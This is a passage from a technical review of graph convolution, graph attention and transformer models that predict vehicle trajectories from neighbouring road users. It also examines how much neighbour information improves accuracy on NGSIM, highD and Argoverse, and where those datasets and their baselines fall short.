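*ILNet* (Zeng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is a good example of what current models store. Each node has the road user's speed, direction of movement, length, width and category, such as vehicle or pedestrian. Each edge has the distance to the neighbour, the direction in which it lies and the difference between the two headings, all measured from the position and heading of the road user that receives the message. In the car-following example, the edge from the leader would hold 24.5 m, straight ahead and no difference in heading, while the edge in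 the opposite direction would hold 24.5 m and directly behind.

Graph and attention models treat the lorry that fell outside the grid like any other neighbour. Its centre is 30.5 m ahead and its length is 16.5 m, so the network has the inputs to calculate the 20 m gap. It still has to learn that calculation, and lorries are rare in NGSIM.

### Graph convolution

The simplest widely used layer comes from Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*. They designed it to sort documents into subjects using the citations between them. For one node, the formula is

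$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W h_j\right)$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $d_i$ is the number of links at node $i$ including one to itself, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ stops the result from growing with the number of neighbours.

A neighbour's weight therefore depends only on how many links it and the target have. If three vehicles are each linked only to the target, each gets a weight of $1/\sqrt{4 \times 2}$, or 0.35, even if one is a stopping leader and another is a car far behind.

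The layer also treats the target vehicle as one of its own neighbours, with the same matrix $W$, which causes real problems in traffic. Suppose a follower at 20 m/s is linked to a leader at 15 m/s. Each car has two links, including one to itself, so every weight is 0.5 and the average speed is 17.5 m/s. Both cars get the same new vector, so the later layers will predict the same movement for both. The average would still be 17.5 m/s if the follower were doing 15 m/s and the leader 20 m/s, even though the follower would no longer be closing on the leader.

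Diehl and colleagues repaired this by removing the link from each vehicle to itself and giving its own state a second matrix $W_s$:

$$h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_i d_j}}\, W h_j + W_s h_i\right)$$

With $W_s = 1$ and $W = -1$, the follower's result is 20 − 15 = 5 m/s, the closing speed that the Intelligent Driver Model uses. On the I-80 recordings, the mean error over 5 seconds was 2.50 m with the second matrix and 3.74 m without it. The original layer also had a larger error than a graph network that linked each vehicle only to itself (2.68 m).

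They also tried weighting each edge by the inverse of the distance, with the target vehicle's link to itself set to 1. A leader 24.5 m away then starts with a weight of 0.04, so the target's own state stands out. This lowered the original layer's error to 2.87 m. Once the target had its own matrix, the distance weights raised the error slightly, to 2.60 m, so the weights had probably helped mainly by separating the target from its neighbours.

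### Graph attention

In a graph attention layer, learned scores decide how much each neighbour counts. Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, compute a score for each edge and turn the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$s_{ij} = \text{LeakyReLU}\left(a^{\top}[W h_i \,\|\, W h_j]\right), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{k \in N(i)} \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad h_i' = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in N(i)} \alpha_{ij} W h_j\right)$$

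The layer concatenates the two transformed vectors ($\|$) and takes the dot product of the result with a learned vector $a$. LeakyReLU then multiplies this score by 0.2 if it is negative. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

Suppose the target vehicle has three neighbours with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. (Veličković and colleagues also count the target among its own neighbours, but the example leaves it out.)

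| Neighbour | Speed | Score | Weight with three neighbours | Weight after the third leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 15 m/s | 2 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Car in the left lane | 25 m/s | 1 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Car behind | 20 m/s | 0 | 0.09 | none |

If $W$ leaves the speeds unchanged, the weighted average is 17.9 m/s with three neighbours and 17.7 m/s with two. When the third car leaves, no input changes size and there is no empty cell to fill. However, the leader's weight rises from 0.67 to 0.73 even though nothing about the leader has changed. Each neighbour's weight depends on which other neighbours are present, because the weights must add up to 1.

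Most models use several sets of weights in parallel, called heads. One head could give most weight to the vehicle ahead while another gives most weight to vehicles in the next lane. A head could also give most weight to the target's own state, which in principle makes a separate weight matrix for that state unnecessary. Diehl and colleagues found that adding the separate matrix still reduced the mean error from 2.32 m to 1.92 m.

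Veličković and colleagues compute the attention score from only the two nodes' vectors. Diehl and colleagues made the score $s_{ij}$ depend on the relative position $e_{ij}$ as well. Without the relative position, the error was 2.40 m.

In this version, position affects how much a neighbour counts, but the message is still $W h_j$, which doesn't contain the position. If the leader is the only neighbour and the target is not in its own list, softmax gives the leader a weight of 1 whether it is 10 m or 100 m away. *SocialFormer* (2024) describes an earlier model, HEAT, that avoids this by joining the edge features to the neighbour's vector and computing both the score and the message from the combined vector. HEAT's edge features include the type of link as well as its measurements, so the model can treat a link between a car and a pedestrian differently from one between two cars. Zeng and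 colleagues also use the edge features in both the score and the message.

Separate tests are needed to determine whether the attention weights show which neighbours actually influenced the prediction.

### Losing count of the neighbours

If each neighbour in the table had an exact duplicate, making six in all, the sum of the exponentials would double and each weight would halve. The layer would still output a weighted average of 17.9 m/s, whereas a plain sum of the speeds would double from 60 to 120 m/s.

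Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) showed in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* that a sum can preserve exactly which kinds of neighbour are present and how many there are of each. A mean keeps only the proportions, and a maximum keeps only which kinds occur. Zhang and Xie (2019) proved in *Improving Attention Mechanism in Graph Neural Networks via Cardinality Preservation* that softmax attention loses the counts, as a mean does, whatever scores it learns.

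How a network combines neighbours' features can greatly affect its accuracy when the nodes look alike. Xu and colleagues tested networks on sorting graphs from the discussion site Reddit into two classes, giving every node the same features. Networks that summed the neighbours' features classified 92.4% of the graphs correctly, while those that averaged them classified 50% correctly, the same as guessing. Zhang and Xie tested a graph attention network on detecting whether a node belongs to a triangle. Its accuracy rose from 78% to 91% when they added an unweighted sum of the neighbours' features to the attention-weighted sum. They also propose multiplying the weighted sum by a factor that depends on the number of neighbours.

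This problem is milder in traffic. Two vehicles can't be in the same place, so no two neighbours have identical features if exact relative positions are included, and Xu and colleagues note that a mean is as powerful as a sum when features rarely repeat. Neighbours can still have similar features, though. A driver waiting to merge may have to wait for one car or a line of six at similar speeds, and the averages could be close even though the wait will be very different.

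Sums also have a drawback, because they grow with the number of neighbours. A network trained on vehicles with about five neighbours would receive totals several times larger in a dense crowd, outside the range it was trained on. Averages and softmax-weighted sums stay in the same range. None of these experiments used traffic, so they don't settle which drawback matters more there.

### Someone still has to choose the edges

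The designer of a graph must choose which pairs of road users get an edge, and this brings back some of the difficulties of choosing where a grid's cells go. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) rewrites more than 200 architectures in one form that separates where information moves from what information moves. Under the paper's assumptions, the edges set a hard limit on the information one round of message passing can use. A vehicle with no chain of edges to the target has no effect on its prediction, however good the message function is.

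Diehl and colleagues compared four rules for linking vehicles in a graph: no links, one link from the car in front, links from up to eight vehicles around the target, and links between all pairs. With 30 vehicles, one link each makes at most 30 links, eight each makes at most 240, and all pairs make 870. With 300 vehicles, the figures are 300, 2,400 and 89,700. Linking up to eight gave the lowest error in their test. They would have preferred the network to learn the links itself, but they call this a very difficult open problem and note that the computation would grow with the square of the number of vehicles, as it does when all pairs are linked.

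Every rule suits some arrangements better than others.

- The eight neighbours are those in front, behind and to the sides, which Diehl and colleagues assign by lane. A motorcycle between two lanes or a car crossing at a junction has no obvious slot, as in Deo and Trivedi's grid.
- Linking a fixed number of the nearest road users works without lanes, but eight pedestrians on a pavement could fill the list and push out an approaching lorry.
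- Linking everyone within a radius has no such limit on numbers, but it has an edge, like the grid. A radius of 100 m would include the slow queue from the earlier example when the gap is about 95 m. A driver closing at 25 m/s would then need to brake at 3.3 m/s², which is firm but possible, whereas the queue entered the grid too late for any car to stop.

Researchers also limit the number of road users to save memory. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) trains a traffic simulation model on up to 32 road users within 100 m of the self-driving car, chosen at random if there are more. If the graph includes only the sampled road users, it can leave out a car that another vehicle is following.

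### Vehicles that are far apart now and will meet later

A graph that connects road users by distance alone can leave out a neighbour on a converging path. Suppose two cars approach a junction at right angles, each travelling at 20 m/s and 80 m from the point where their paths cross. They are 113 m apart, so a graph with a 100 m radius has no edge between them, even though both will reach the crossing point in 4 seconds.

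Learned weights do not necessarily solve this. Mercat and colleagues' attention model calculated its weights from past tracks alone. *Leveraging Future Relationship Reasoning for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Park, Ryu and colleagues, 2023) shows a scene in which that model gave a low weight to a pair of vehicles whose paths were about to join.

Park and colleagues make the links depend on where the vehicles are likely to go, in four steps.

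1. From each vehicle's past track and a map, the model estimates the probability $\tau_{i\ell}(t)$ that vehicle $i$ will be on lane segment $\ell$ at each future time step $t$.
2. A graph convolution over the lane segments spreads these values to connected segments, such as the next one along, the one alongside or another in the same junction. A vehicle affects others in adjacent lanes as well as in its own.
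3. For every pair of vehicles, the model multiplies the smoothed values segment by segment and adds the products, which gives a measure of proximity at each future step:

$$\text{PR}_{ij}(t) = \sum_{\ell} \tilde{\tau}_{i\ell}(t)\, \tilde{\tau}_{j\ell}(t)$$

4. A network turns this proximity and the two past tracks into the features of the edge between the vehicles, and message passing then works as usual.

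The two cars at the junction have zero proximity now because they are on different segments. Suppose the model predicts that in 4 seconds the target has a 0.7 chance of being on the segment where the paths cross, and the other car has a 0.6 chance. Before any smoothing, that segment contributes 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 to their proximity, however far apart they are now.

The model predicts a Gaussian mixture over edge features and samples from it, because it is still uncertain which car will go first. In Park and colleagues' illustrations, one sample produces a path that passes ahead of the other vehicle and another produces a path that waits. During training, they calculate the same proximity from the actual future and push the predicted mixture towards it.

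On nuScenes, the mean error of the single best-ranked path over 6 seconds fell from 3.23 m, for a baseline with attention over past tracks, to 2.89 m. Over 3 seconds the error fell from 1.26 m to 1.19 m, about half the percentage improvement, as one would expect if the method helps with encounters between vehicles that are still some way off. Removing only the lane probabilities raised the 6-second error to 3.21 m, almost the same as the baseline's, so almost all of the gain came from estimating future lanes, not from the more elaborate edges.

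The method estimates lane probabilities from each vehicle's own track, before any interaction, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong link. It also needs a map and road users who keep to lanes, which rules out much of the traffic that Chandra and colleagues recorded. *Intra-Agent Motion and Inter-Agent Relation Learning for Map-Free Trajectory Prediction* (2025) uses no map. Its model predicts a goal for each vehicle from the tracks, then uses the goals to update both nodes and edges before the last round of messages.

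Zeng and colleagues instead look for neighbours' intentions in recorded motion. For a past moment $t$, they link the target's state at $t$ to each neighbour's state at $t+1$, which has also been recorded. The network can then learn how a neighbour's next move followed from the situation at $t$. This requires no guess about the future, but it still links only neighbours within a fixed radius.

### Attention in transformers is message passing on a complete graph

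Most recent predictors use transformers, which also underlie language models. A transformer works on tokens, vectors that each stand for one item. In a language model a token is a word or part of one, and in a predictor it may be a road user or a short piece of lane. Each layer computes

$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(W_Q h_i \cdot W_K h_j\right), \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, W_V h_j$$

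where the sum runs over all tokens, including $i$ itself. The product of the "query" $W_Q h_i$ and the "key" $W_K h_j$ gives the score, and the "value" $W_V h_j$ is what the layer passes on.

Joshi shows that a transformer layer is message passing on a complete graph, where every token is a neighbour of every other. The message from $j$ to $i$ is $w_{ij} W_V h_j$, the aggregation is a sum, and the update is the small network that follows, applied to $h_i + \tilde{h}_i$. A graph attention network is a transformer in which each node attends only to the nodes linked to it. The main difference in the formulas is that the graph attention network of Veličković and colleagues computes the score with a small network, while the transformer uses a dot product.

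Here too, the update adds the target's own vector separately, so the target's information isn't lost in an average with its neighbours. As in graph attention, the weights add up to 1, so the attention step's output can fail to reflect how many identical neighbours there are.

The complete graph removes the need to choose edges. Its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes, but this matters less than it might seem because a transformer computes all its scores at once by multiplying full matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly. With a sparse graph, the processor must look up each node's neighbours and gather their messages, which is much slower at typical sizes. For this reason, Joshi describes transformers as graph networks "currently winning the hardware lottery".

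For a scene with 30 vehicles and 500 lane segments, each represented by one token, full attention computes about 281,000 scores per head in every layer. If each token attended to only 32 others, there would be about 17,000 scores. Many predictors therefore divide the attention into smaller parts or limit it to nearby tokens, which means the designer again has to choose the edges between tokens.

### How recent predictors encode position

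A transformer's attention sum doesn't encode layout either, so the model needs positions as input. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) describes the common method of measuring every position in one frame centred on the target vehicle. A small network turns each token's position and heading into a vector, and the model adds that vector to the token. *SHARP* (2026) writes the pose as $(x, y, \sin\gamma, \cos\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the heading. The sine and cosine give headings of 359° and 1° similar values.

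A target-centred frame gives each token's position relative to the target, and the model can learn attention scores that compare two tokens' positions. Each target needs its own frame, so the model has to encode the scene ten times to predict ten vehicles. A single frame for the whole scene avoids this repetition, but the same manoeuvre then has different coordinates on different roads, and the network has to learn to ignore the difference.

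The alternative is to encode the relation between each pair. *UniMotion* (2026) uses relative positions in its attention, and Zeng and colleagues use them in their edge features, so moving or turning the whole scene does not change the result. *Apollo World* (2026) computes attention weights from the tokens' features and their relative position and heading, using an encoding from an earlier predictor, MTR++. *SIPTraj* (2026) adds two terms to each attention score, one based on relative position and velocity and one that reduces the weight with distance. In all of these models, the relative pose serves as the edge feature in Gilmer and colleagues' formula.

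With 530 tokens and 128 numbers for each token and each pair, a model must store 36 million numbers in memory for the pair encodings, compared with about 68,000 for the tokens. *DRoPE* (2025) describes the choice between these frames as a trade-off between accuracy, computing time and memory, and tries to avoid it with rotary encoding, a technique from language models.

Rotary encoding rotates parts of each query and key through an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two angles affects the product of a query and a key, so, as *Autoregressive Meta-Actions for Unified Controllable Trajectory Generation* (2025) explains, attention scores depend on relative position although the model never calculates it for any pair. In the simplest case, where the query and key are the same vector of length 1 before rotation, the product is $\cos(k(x_i - x_j))$. If $k$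 is 0.02 radians per metre, a leader 24.5 m ahead gives $\cos(0.49)$, or 0.88, anywhere on the road. Using several values of $k$ lets the model distinguish distances that have the same cosine at one value.

Rotary position embedding needs a change to handle headings because, unlike positions, they repeat after a full turn. Headings of 359° and 1° are 2° apart, but subtracting them gives 358°. With a multiplier of 0.5, this difference becomes 179° and its cosine is almost −1, as if the cars were facing opposite ways. *DRoPE* fixes the multiplier at 1, so the difference stays at 358° and its cosine is 0.999.

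Plain rotary encoding of $x$ and $y$ is not quite equivalent to Zeng and colleagues' edges. It relies on differences in $x$ and $y$, which change when the whole scene rotates, while the edges use a distance and an angle measured from the vehicle's own heading, which stay the same.

### Links between vehicles and the map

Recent predictors also treat pieces of the map as nodes. A lane segment has edges to the segment before it, the one after it and those alongside. In Zeng and colleagues' model, each vehicle then attends to the lane segments within a fixed radius, so its representation includes information about where the road allows it to go.

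The order of attention steps varies between models. *UniMotion* applies attention over each vehicle's past, then between vehicles and the map, then between vehicles. *Recall to Predict* (2026) first applies attention among road users and, separately, among lanes and traffic lights, then across all of them together. *SHARP* has a single kind of layer in which all road users and lane segments attend to one another.

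Map nodes can also connect vehicles indirectly. The two cars approaching the junction are too far apart to share an edge, but if both have links to the segment where their paths cross, information can go from one car to the segment and on to the other. This works only if messages go from vehicles to lanes as well as from lanes to vehicles. The joint attention in *SHARP* allows both. *Trajectory Prediction with Graph-based Dual-scale Context Fusion* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) does this explicitly, passing the vehicles' features to the lane graph and then back.

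They also found that two lanes crossing in a junction, which overlap on the ground, may be many links apart in a lane graph or have no route between them. They add a second set of nodes, spaced 1 m apart over the whole drivable area, and connect each one to the nodes around it unless an obstacle is in the way. Messages can then take a short route across the junction.

Points 1 m apart nearly form a grid, and some of the newest models explicitly combine grids with attention. *SIPTraj* works without a map, and its tokens take information from a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid of the surroundings seen from above. *Apollo World* uses attention between road users, then adds information from the occupancy cells around each one. These models connect road users with edges and use the grid to describe the space between them.

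## Accuracy tests on recorded traffic, with and without neighbours

The most direct way to find out whether neighbours help is to train a model twice, once with the neighbours' tracks and once with only the target vehicle's track, and compare the two versions on recordings held back from training. The difference in accuracy is the average benefit of neighbour information for that model on that dataset. The second version has to train without neighbours from the start, because a model that has learned to use neighbours can do badly without them even where a model that never had them would do well. Jost, Paparusso and colleagues (2026), in *Super Agents and Confounders*, instead removed neighbours from models that had already learned to use them.

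### The 2018 results on NGSIM

Deo and Trivedi compared seven models on the two NGSIM motorways, testing on a quarter of the trajectories from each recording period. Errors are RMSE in metres, and the last column gives the negative log-likelihood.

| Model | Neighbours | 1 s | 3 s | 5 s | NLL at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | no | 0.73 | 3.13 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| LSTM, target vehicle only | no | 0.68 | 2.91 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
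| Earlier mixture model, hand-designed interaction | yes | 0.66 | 2.75 | 5.99 | 5.93 |
| Imitation learning | yes | 0.69 | 2.55 | 4.71 | – |
| LSTM, fully connected grid | yes | 0.65 | 2.16 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| LSTM, convolutional grid | yes | 0.61 | 2.09 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| LSTM, convolutional grid, six manoeuvres | yes | 0.62 | 2.13 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

Replacing constant velocity with a trained LSTM lowered the error at 5 seconds by 0.41 m. Adding neighbours to the LSTM through a grid with a fully connected layer lowered it by another 1.72 m, or 27%. Replacing the fully connected layer with convolution lowered it by only 0.18 m more, about a tenth of the reduction from adding neighbours.

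The benefit grows with the prediction horizon. The fully connected grid reduced the error by 0.03 m, about 4%, at 1 second and by 26% at 3 seconds. This fits the car-following example, where gentle braking leaves the rear car only 0.6 m from the constant-velocity prediction after 1 second but 15 m from it after 5.

The imitation-learning model drove one vehicle at a time while the others followed their recorded paths, so it had the neighbours' true positions during the 5 seconds it was predicting. Its error was still higher than that of the grid models, which had only past data. However, Deo and Trivedi took its figures from the original paper, so it may not have been tested on exactly the same samples.

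The table gives one figure per model and does not show how much the figures would vary with different random starting weights. The 1.72 m gap is probably too large to be chance. The 0.18 m gap could more easily be chance, and the order reversed when Hasan and colleagues rebuilt both grids in one code base. The models with neighbours also have extra layers, so some of their gain may come from having a bigger network.

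### Graph networks with different edges

To deal with both problems, Diehl and colleagues trained every network ten times with different random seeds and reported the spread. They also kept the networks simple, with two graph layers, a plain output layer and no recurrent parts, so that any difference would come from the graph. The networks received one position and velocity per second for 5 seconds and predicted the next 5 seconds. For the I-80 motorway, they trained on two of the three 15-minute recordings and used the third for validation and testing.

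The first comparison used the same graph attention network with four ways of choosing edges. The table gives means and standard deviations over the runs.

| Edges | Mean error over 5 s (m) | Error at 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Each vehicle to itself only | 2.68 ± 0.05 | 5.08 ± 0.08 |
| From the car ahead | 2.70 ± 0.04 | 5.11 ± 0.07 |
| From up to eight surrounding vehicles | 1.93 ± 0.08 | 3.47 ± 0.13 |
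| Between all vehicles (three runs only) | 2.41 ± 0.02 | 4.42 ± 0.03 |

With only self-links, the network has the same layers but receives no information about neighbours. Its error is 0.75 m higher than with eight neighbours, and network size cannot explain the difference.

The link from the car ahead gave no benefit, which is surprising because the Intelligent Driver Model uses no other neighbour to calculate a driver's acceleration. The network's design may be part of the reason. As the previous section explained, the attention weights may ignore distance when there is only one neighbour, in which case the network had the leader's speed but not the gap. The result is therefore weak evidence that the car ahead does not matter.

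Linking all vehicles gave a higher error than the eight-neighbour graph, even though it includes every edge in that graph, and the network ran about 50 times slower. The extra edges probably made it harder for the network to learn which vehicles to give the most weight.

How the network uses the edges matters as much as which edges it has. Both changes described in the previous section lowered the attention network's error at 5 seconds. Using separate weights for the target vehicle lowered it by about 0.5 m, and adding relative position to the edges lowered it by about 1.0 m.

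Diehl and colleagues then compared the best designs with three baselines, on I-80 and on the German motorways of highD.

| Model | I-80, mean error (m) | I-80, at 5 s (m) | highD, mean error (m) | highD, at 5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph attention with relative position | 1.89 ± 0.02 | 3.40 | 0.47 ± 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Graph attention without relative position | 2.39 ± 0.03 | 4.46 | 0.49 ± 0.07 | 1.06 |
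| Graph convolution | 2.51 ± 0.07 | 4.69 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 1.10 |
| Network without neighbours | 2.78 ± 0.08 | 5.22 | 0.45 ± 0.06 | 1.09 |
| Constant velocity | 2.58 | 5.00 | 1.09 | 2.66 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 3.10 | 6.60 | 1.12 | 2.66 |

On I-80, the best graph network cut the mean error by about 30% compared with the network without neighbours. More than half of that reduction came from relative position.

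The 30% gain is measured against a weak baseline, though. The learned network without neighbours had an error of 2.78 m, worse than the 2.58 m of constant velocity, which needs no training. The network may have learned patterns from the first two recordings that did not hold in the third. Diehl and colleagues describe the gain in their conclusion as over 30% against the best baseline, but against constant velocity it is 27%. They also tuned the graph's design on I-80 and describe no similar search for the network without neighbours.

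Including neighbours made no measurable difference to accuracy on highD. All the learned networks had less than half the error of a constant-velocity model, and the network without neighbours had the lowest mean error, though not by a significant margin. Diehl and colleagues attribute this to how little the vehicles interact in those recordings, which contain no traffic jams and, in most cases, no slip roads. The spread between runs was large relative to the errors, so the test could also have missed a gain of a few per cent.

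### Stronger baselines without neighbours

A weak baseline can inflate the benefit of neighbours, so the 2018 baselines need checking. Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues (2019) did this in *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset*, using Deo and Trivedi's published data-processing code. Their constant-velocity baseline had an RMSE of 6.70 m at 5 seconds, against the published 6.68 m. Their retrained LSTM without neighbours had an RMSE of 6.26 m, against 6.27 m. The original baselines were therefore sound.

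They then built a better model that still used only the target vehicle's track. An LSTM predicts the vehicle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements, then turns the jerk into speed and position. Because the filter follows the physics of motion, the predicted path always has inertia, which an ordinary decoder has to learn. The RMSE fell to 5.95 m.

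Against this baseline, the benefit of the fully connected grid falls from 1.72 m to 1.40 m, or from 27% to 24%. A model with neighbours could use the same filter, so the benefit in a fair comparison may be between these figures.

At 5 seconds, all three single-vehicle models had a miss rate of 71%, meaning that 71% of their predictions were more than 2 m off. The best model's RMSE was nevertheless 0.75 m lower than the worst's, because RMSE can improve entirely through large errors becoming somewhat smaller.

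When several guesses were allowed, a model that ignored neighbours did better than one that used them. Mercat and colleagues made six copies of the constant-velocity prediction and varied their speeds with a standard deviation of 10%, which at 10 m/s is a difference of 5 m after 5 seconds. All six paths missed by more than 2 m in 30% of cases, against 44% for convolutional social pooling with its six manoeuvres. Four of those manoeuvres are lane changes, but the vehicles in NGSIM vary mainly in speed, and the constant-velocity copies did best with no variation in direction. The comparison therefore mostly reflects where each model places its guesses, so a best-of-six score is a poor measure of how well a model uses its neighbours.

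### Testing on a different road

Diehl and colleagues trained and tested on the same stretch of road, but a self-driving car goes to places its model has never seen. Anderson, Vasudevan and Johnson-Roberson (2021), in *A Kinematic Model for Trajectory Prediction in General Highway Scenarios*, therefore trained each learned model on one of the two NGSIM motorways and tested it on the other, then swapped the two roads. They did the same with highD, splitting its six motorways into two groups of three.

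Their own model needs no training. For each lane the target vehicle could take, and each vehicle it could follow in that lane, a set of equations describes how a driver would approach a preferred gap and speed. The model then weights these possibilities by how well each one explains the last 3 seconds. They made a version without interaction by removing the other vehicles from the input. Both versions use the same equations and settings, so any difference in accuracy comes from the information about other vehicles.

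Every test was run twice, once with an overhead view and once with a driver's view. In the overhead view, each model had the complete tracks. In the driver's view, it had only the vehicles within 50 m that were not hidden behind another vehicle. The errors below are average distances in metres between predicted and actual positions over 5 seconds.

| Model | Neighbours | NGSIM, overhead | highD, overhead | NGSIM, driver's view | highD, driver's view |
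|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | no | 3.56 | 2.56 | 3.80 | 2.68 |
| Kinematic model | no | 3.69 | 1.79 | 4.01 | 2.36 |
| Kinematic model | yes | 3.14 | 1.51 | 3.53 | 1.88 |
| Social LSTM | yes | 4.10 | 2.42 | 4.24 | 2.73 |
| Social GAN (pooling over all road users) | yes | 2.85 | 3.03 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Multi-agent tensor fusion (Zhao and colleagues) | yes | 2.50 | 2.11 | 3.39 | 2.68 |

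Adding neighbours reduced the kinematic model's error by 15% on NGSIM and 16% on highD, with full views. This disagrees with Diehl and colleagues' result on highD, most likely because the models differ in strength. A trained network with 5 seconds of history predicts most of what happens on a quiet motorway from the vehicle's own track, so information about neighbours helps it less than it helps simple equations. The figures are not comparable, because Anderson and colleagues measured the average distance over many sampled paths and Diehl and colleagues measured the error of a single path.

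Using neighbours did not guarantee better predictions on an unfamiliar road. On NGSIM, both Social LSTM and the kinematic model without neighbours did worse than constant velocity. Social LSTM did badly partly because its sampled paths spread widely. Anderson and colleagues also measured the distance from the true position within which a fifth of the samples fell, and Social LSTM had the shortest distance on NGSIM. Its best samples were good, but the rest raised its average error.

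The advantage of neighbour models also shrank when the models were limited to what a driver could see. Tensor fusion beat constant velocity by 30% on NGSIM when every vehicle was visible and by 11% when some were hidden. On highD, its advantage fell from 18% to zero. Anderson and colleagues filled in the hidden positions for the learned models by assuming constant velocity, and networks trained on data with such gaps might do better. Even so, the benefit for a car that relies on its own sensors is probably smaller than the benefit measured from overhead video.

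### How far NGSIM can be trusted

Much of the evidence that including neighbours improves prediction comes from NGSIM, whose tracks contain errors that particularly affect this question. Diehl and colleagues list undetected cars and bounding boxes that do not overlap the vehicle. They smoothed the positions before training, but that may not be enough. Coifman and Li (2017) concluded in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no cleaning or interpolation of the published tracks could correct the errors.

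The gap between a car and the one in front is the main quantity in car-following, and it is often wrong in the NGSIM data. The slides *NGSIM Data Error Analysis and Reconstruction* report that 4.0% to 12.4% of leader–follower pairs, depending on the recording, have physically impossible spacing. Errors are also more common where drivers react to one another most. According to *Spatial-Temporal Map Vehicle Trajectory Detection* (2022), tracks drift more often as vehicles join or leave a congested platoon, and they have problems at almost every shockwave, the band of braking that travels backwards through a queue. Buses and lorries have large position errors because the software assumed that every visible point of a vehicle lay on the road surface.

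Coifman manually re-extracted the vehicles at an NGSIM site from the video. The new data had 23% more vehicles, tracked over a 14% longer distance, and corrected errors in the scale of the original. A model trained on the original data had a neighbour missing from its input wherever one of the extra vehicles was close to others.

These errors could make the measured benefit too small or too large. Random errors in a leader's position make the neighbour information less useful, so the true benefit may be larger. Errors common to several vehicles could inflate the measured benefit. If one camera's scale is wrong, the leader's speed appears to change when it enters that camera's view, and the follower's appears to change a few seconds later. A network given neighbours could learn to predict the second false change from the first, and the test would count this as a benefit even though the follower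 had not reacted to the leader. Nobody seems to have measured how large either effect is. Mercat and colleagues point out that even a perfect prediction would have a positive error on this data.

*Lane-Aware Graph Attention Network for Multi-Vehicle Trajectory Prediction in Expressway Merge Zones* (2026) reports an average error of 17.4 m on NGSIM at a horizon of only 1 second, and attributes it to the use of raw, unfiltered tracks. Assuming constant velocity gives an RMSE of about 0.7 m at 1 second in the tests by Deo and Trivedi and by Mercat and colleagues. Measurement errors are unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the model or its set-up probably also has a fault.

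The test samples are far from independent. Deo and Trivedi cut the tracks into 8-second segments starting every tenth of a second, so consecutive segments share 7.9 seconds. The test set that Mercat and colleagues built with the same code has more than 1.5 million segments. Without overlap there would be roughly 19,000, from perhaps 2,300 vehicles, many in the same few queues. Overlap does not bias the average, but it lets a single traffic jam contribute thousands of near-identical samples.

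When the data are split by vehicle, some test vehicles will have driven alongside training vehicles in the same traffic jam, unless the test vehicles come from a separate stretch of time. Diehl and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting by recording, and Anderson and colleagues use a stricter split by site.

Most of the samples are also uneventful. *X-TRACK* (2025) balanced the manoeuvres so that lane keeping would not dominate, which left 2,337 scenarios from NGSIM, only 471 of them for testing, and 13,722 from highD.

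### Scenes chosen for interaction

One way to deal with uneventful data is to test only on scenes where vehicles interact. Bhattacharyya, Huang and Czarnecki (2024) did this in *SSL-Interactions* with Argoverse, a dataset of city driving in Miami and Pittsburgh. Models tested on Argoverse predict the next 3 seconds of motion from 2 seconds of history and a map. They kept a scene if the target vehicle's path came within a set distance of another road user's path, even if the two were there at different times. They dropped oncoming vehicles unless the target was turning left across them. This left 18,592 of the 39,472 validation scenes.

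The model predicts six paths from the vehicles' tracks and the map, and was tested with and without an attention layer between vehicles. On the chosen scenes, adding the layer reduced the final error of the best of the six paths by 11%, from 1.516 m to 1.351 m. The final error of the single most probable path fell by only 5%, from 4.006 m to 3.814 m. The miss rate fell from 19.9% to 16.7%.

They then gave the attention layer extra training tasks, such as predicting whether two vehicles would move closer together or further apart. This task worked best and lowered the error to 1.279 m. The extra tasks trained only the attention layer, and adding them to the model without that layer changed almost nothing. The error fell by 8.1% for road users that interacted with the target vehicle and by about 1% in cases without interaction. A general improvement in motion prediction should have helped both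 groups about equally, so the difference is good evidence that the layer learned something about interaction.

The selection is fairly loose, however. It keeps nearly half of all validation scenes, and two cars can drive close together without either influencing the other. Before the extra training, the interacting road users were also easier to predict, with an error of 1.279 m against 1.459 m in the cases without interaction.

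Zeng and colleagues found that most vehicles in Argoverse simply follow the car ahead or turn, and they set stricter conditions for their subset of it. A scene had to be at a junction, the target had to change direction by at least 10°, and another road user had to stay within 5 m of it for at least 25 time steps. A constant-velocity prediction also had to miss the target's final position by more than 5 m. This last condition guarantees that the simplest baseline does badly, so comparing other models with it on this subset would not mean much, though a comparison between two learned models, one with neighbours and one without, would still be fair.

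### Dangerous moments in an average

Even a subset chosen for interaction consists mostly of ordinary driving, so its mean error is a poor measure of accuracy in the rare moments when a prediction could prevent a crash. If one test scene in a thousand is a near-collision, and neighbour information cuts the error there from 10 m to 2 m, the mean over all scenes falls by 8 mm. In Diehl and colleagues' test on I-80, the best network's mean error varied by 20 mm between runs that differed only in their random seeds, so an 8 mm improvement would not be visible.

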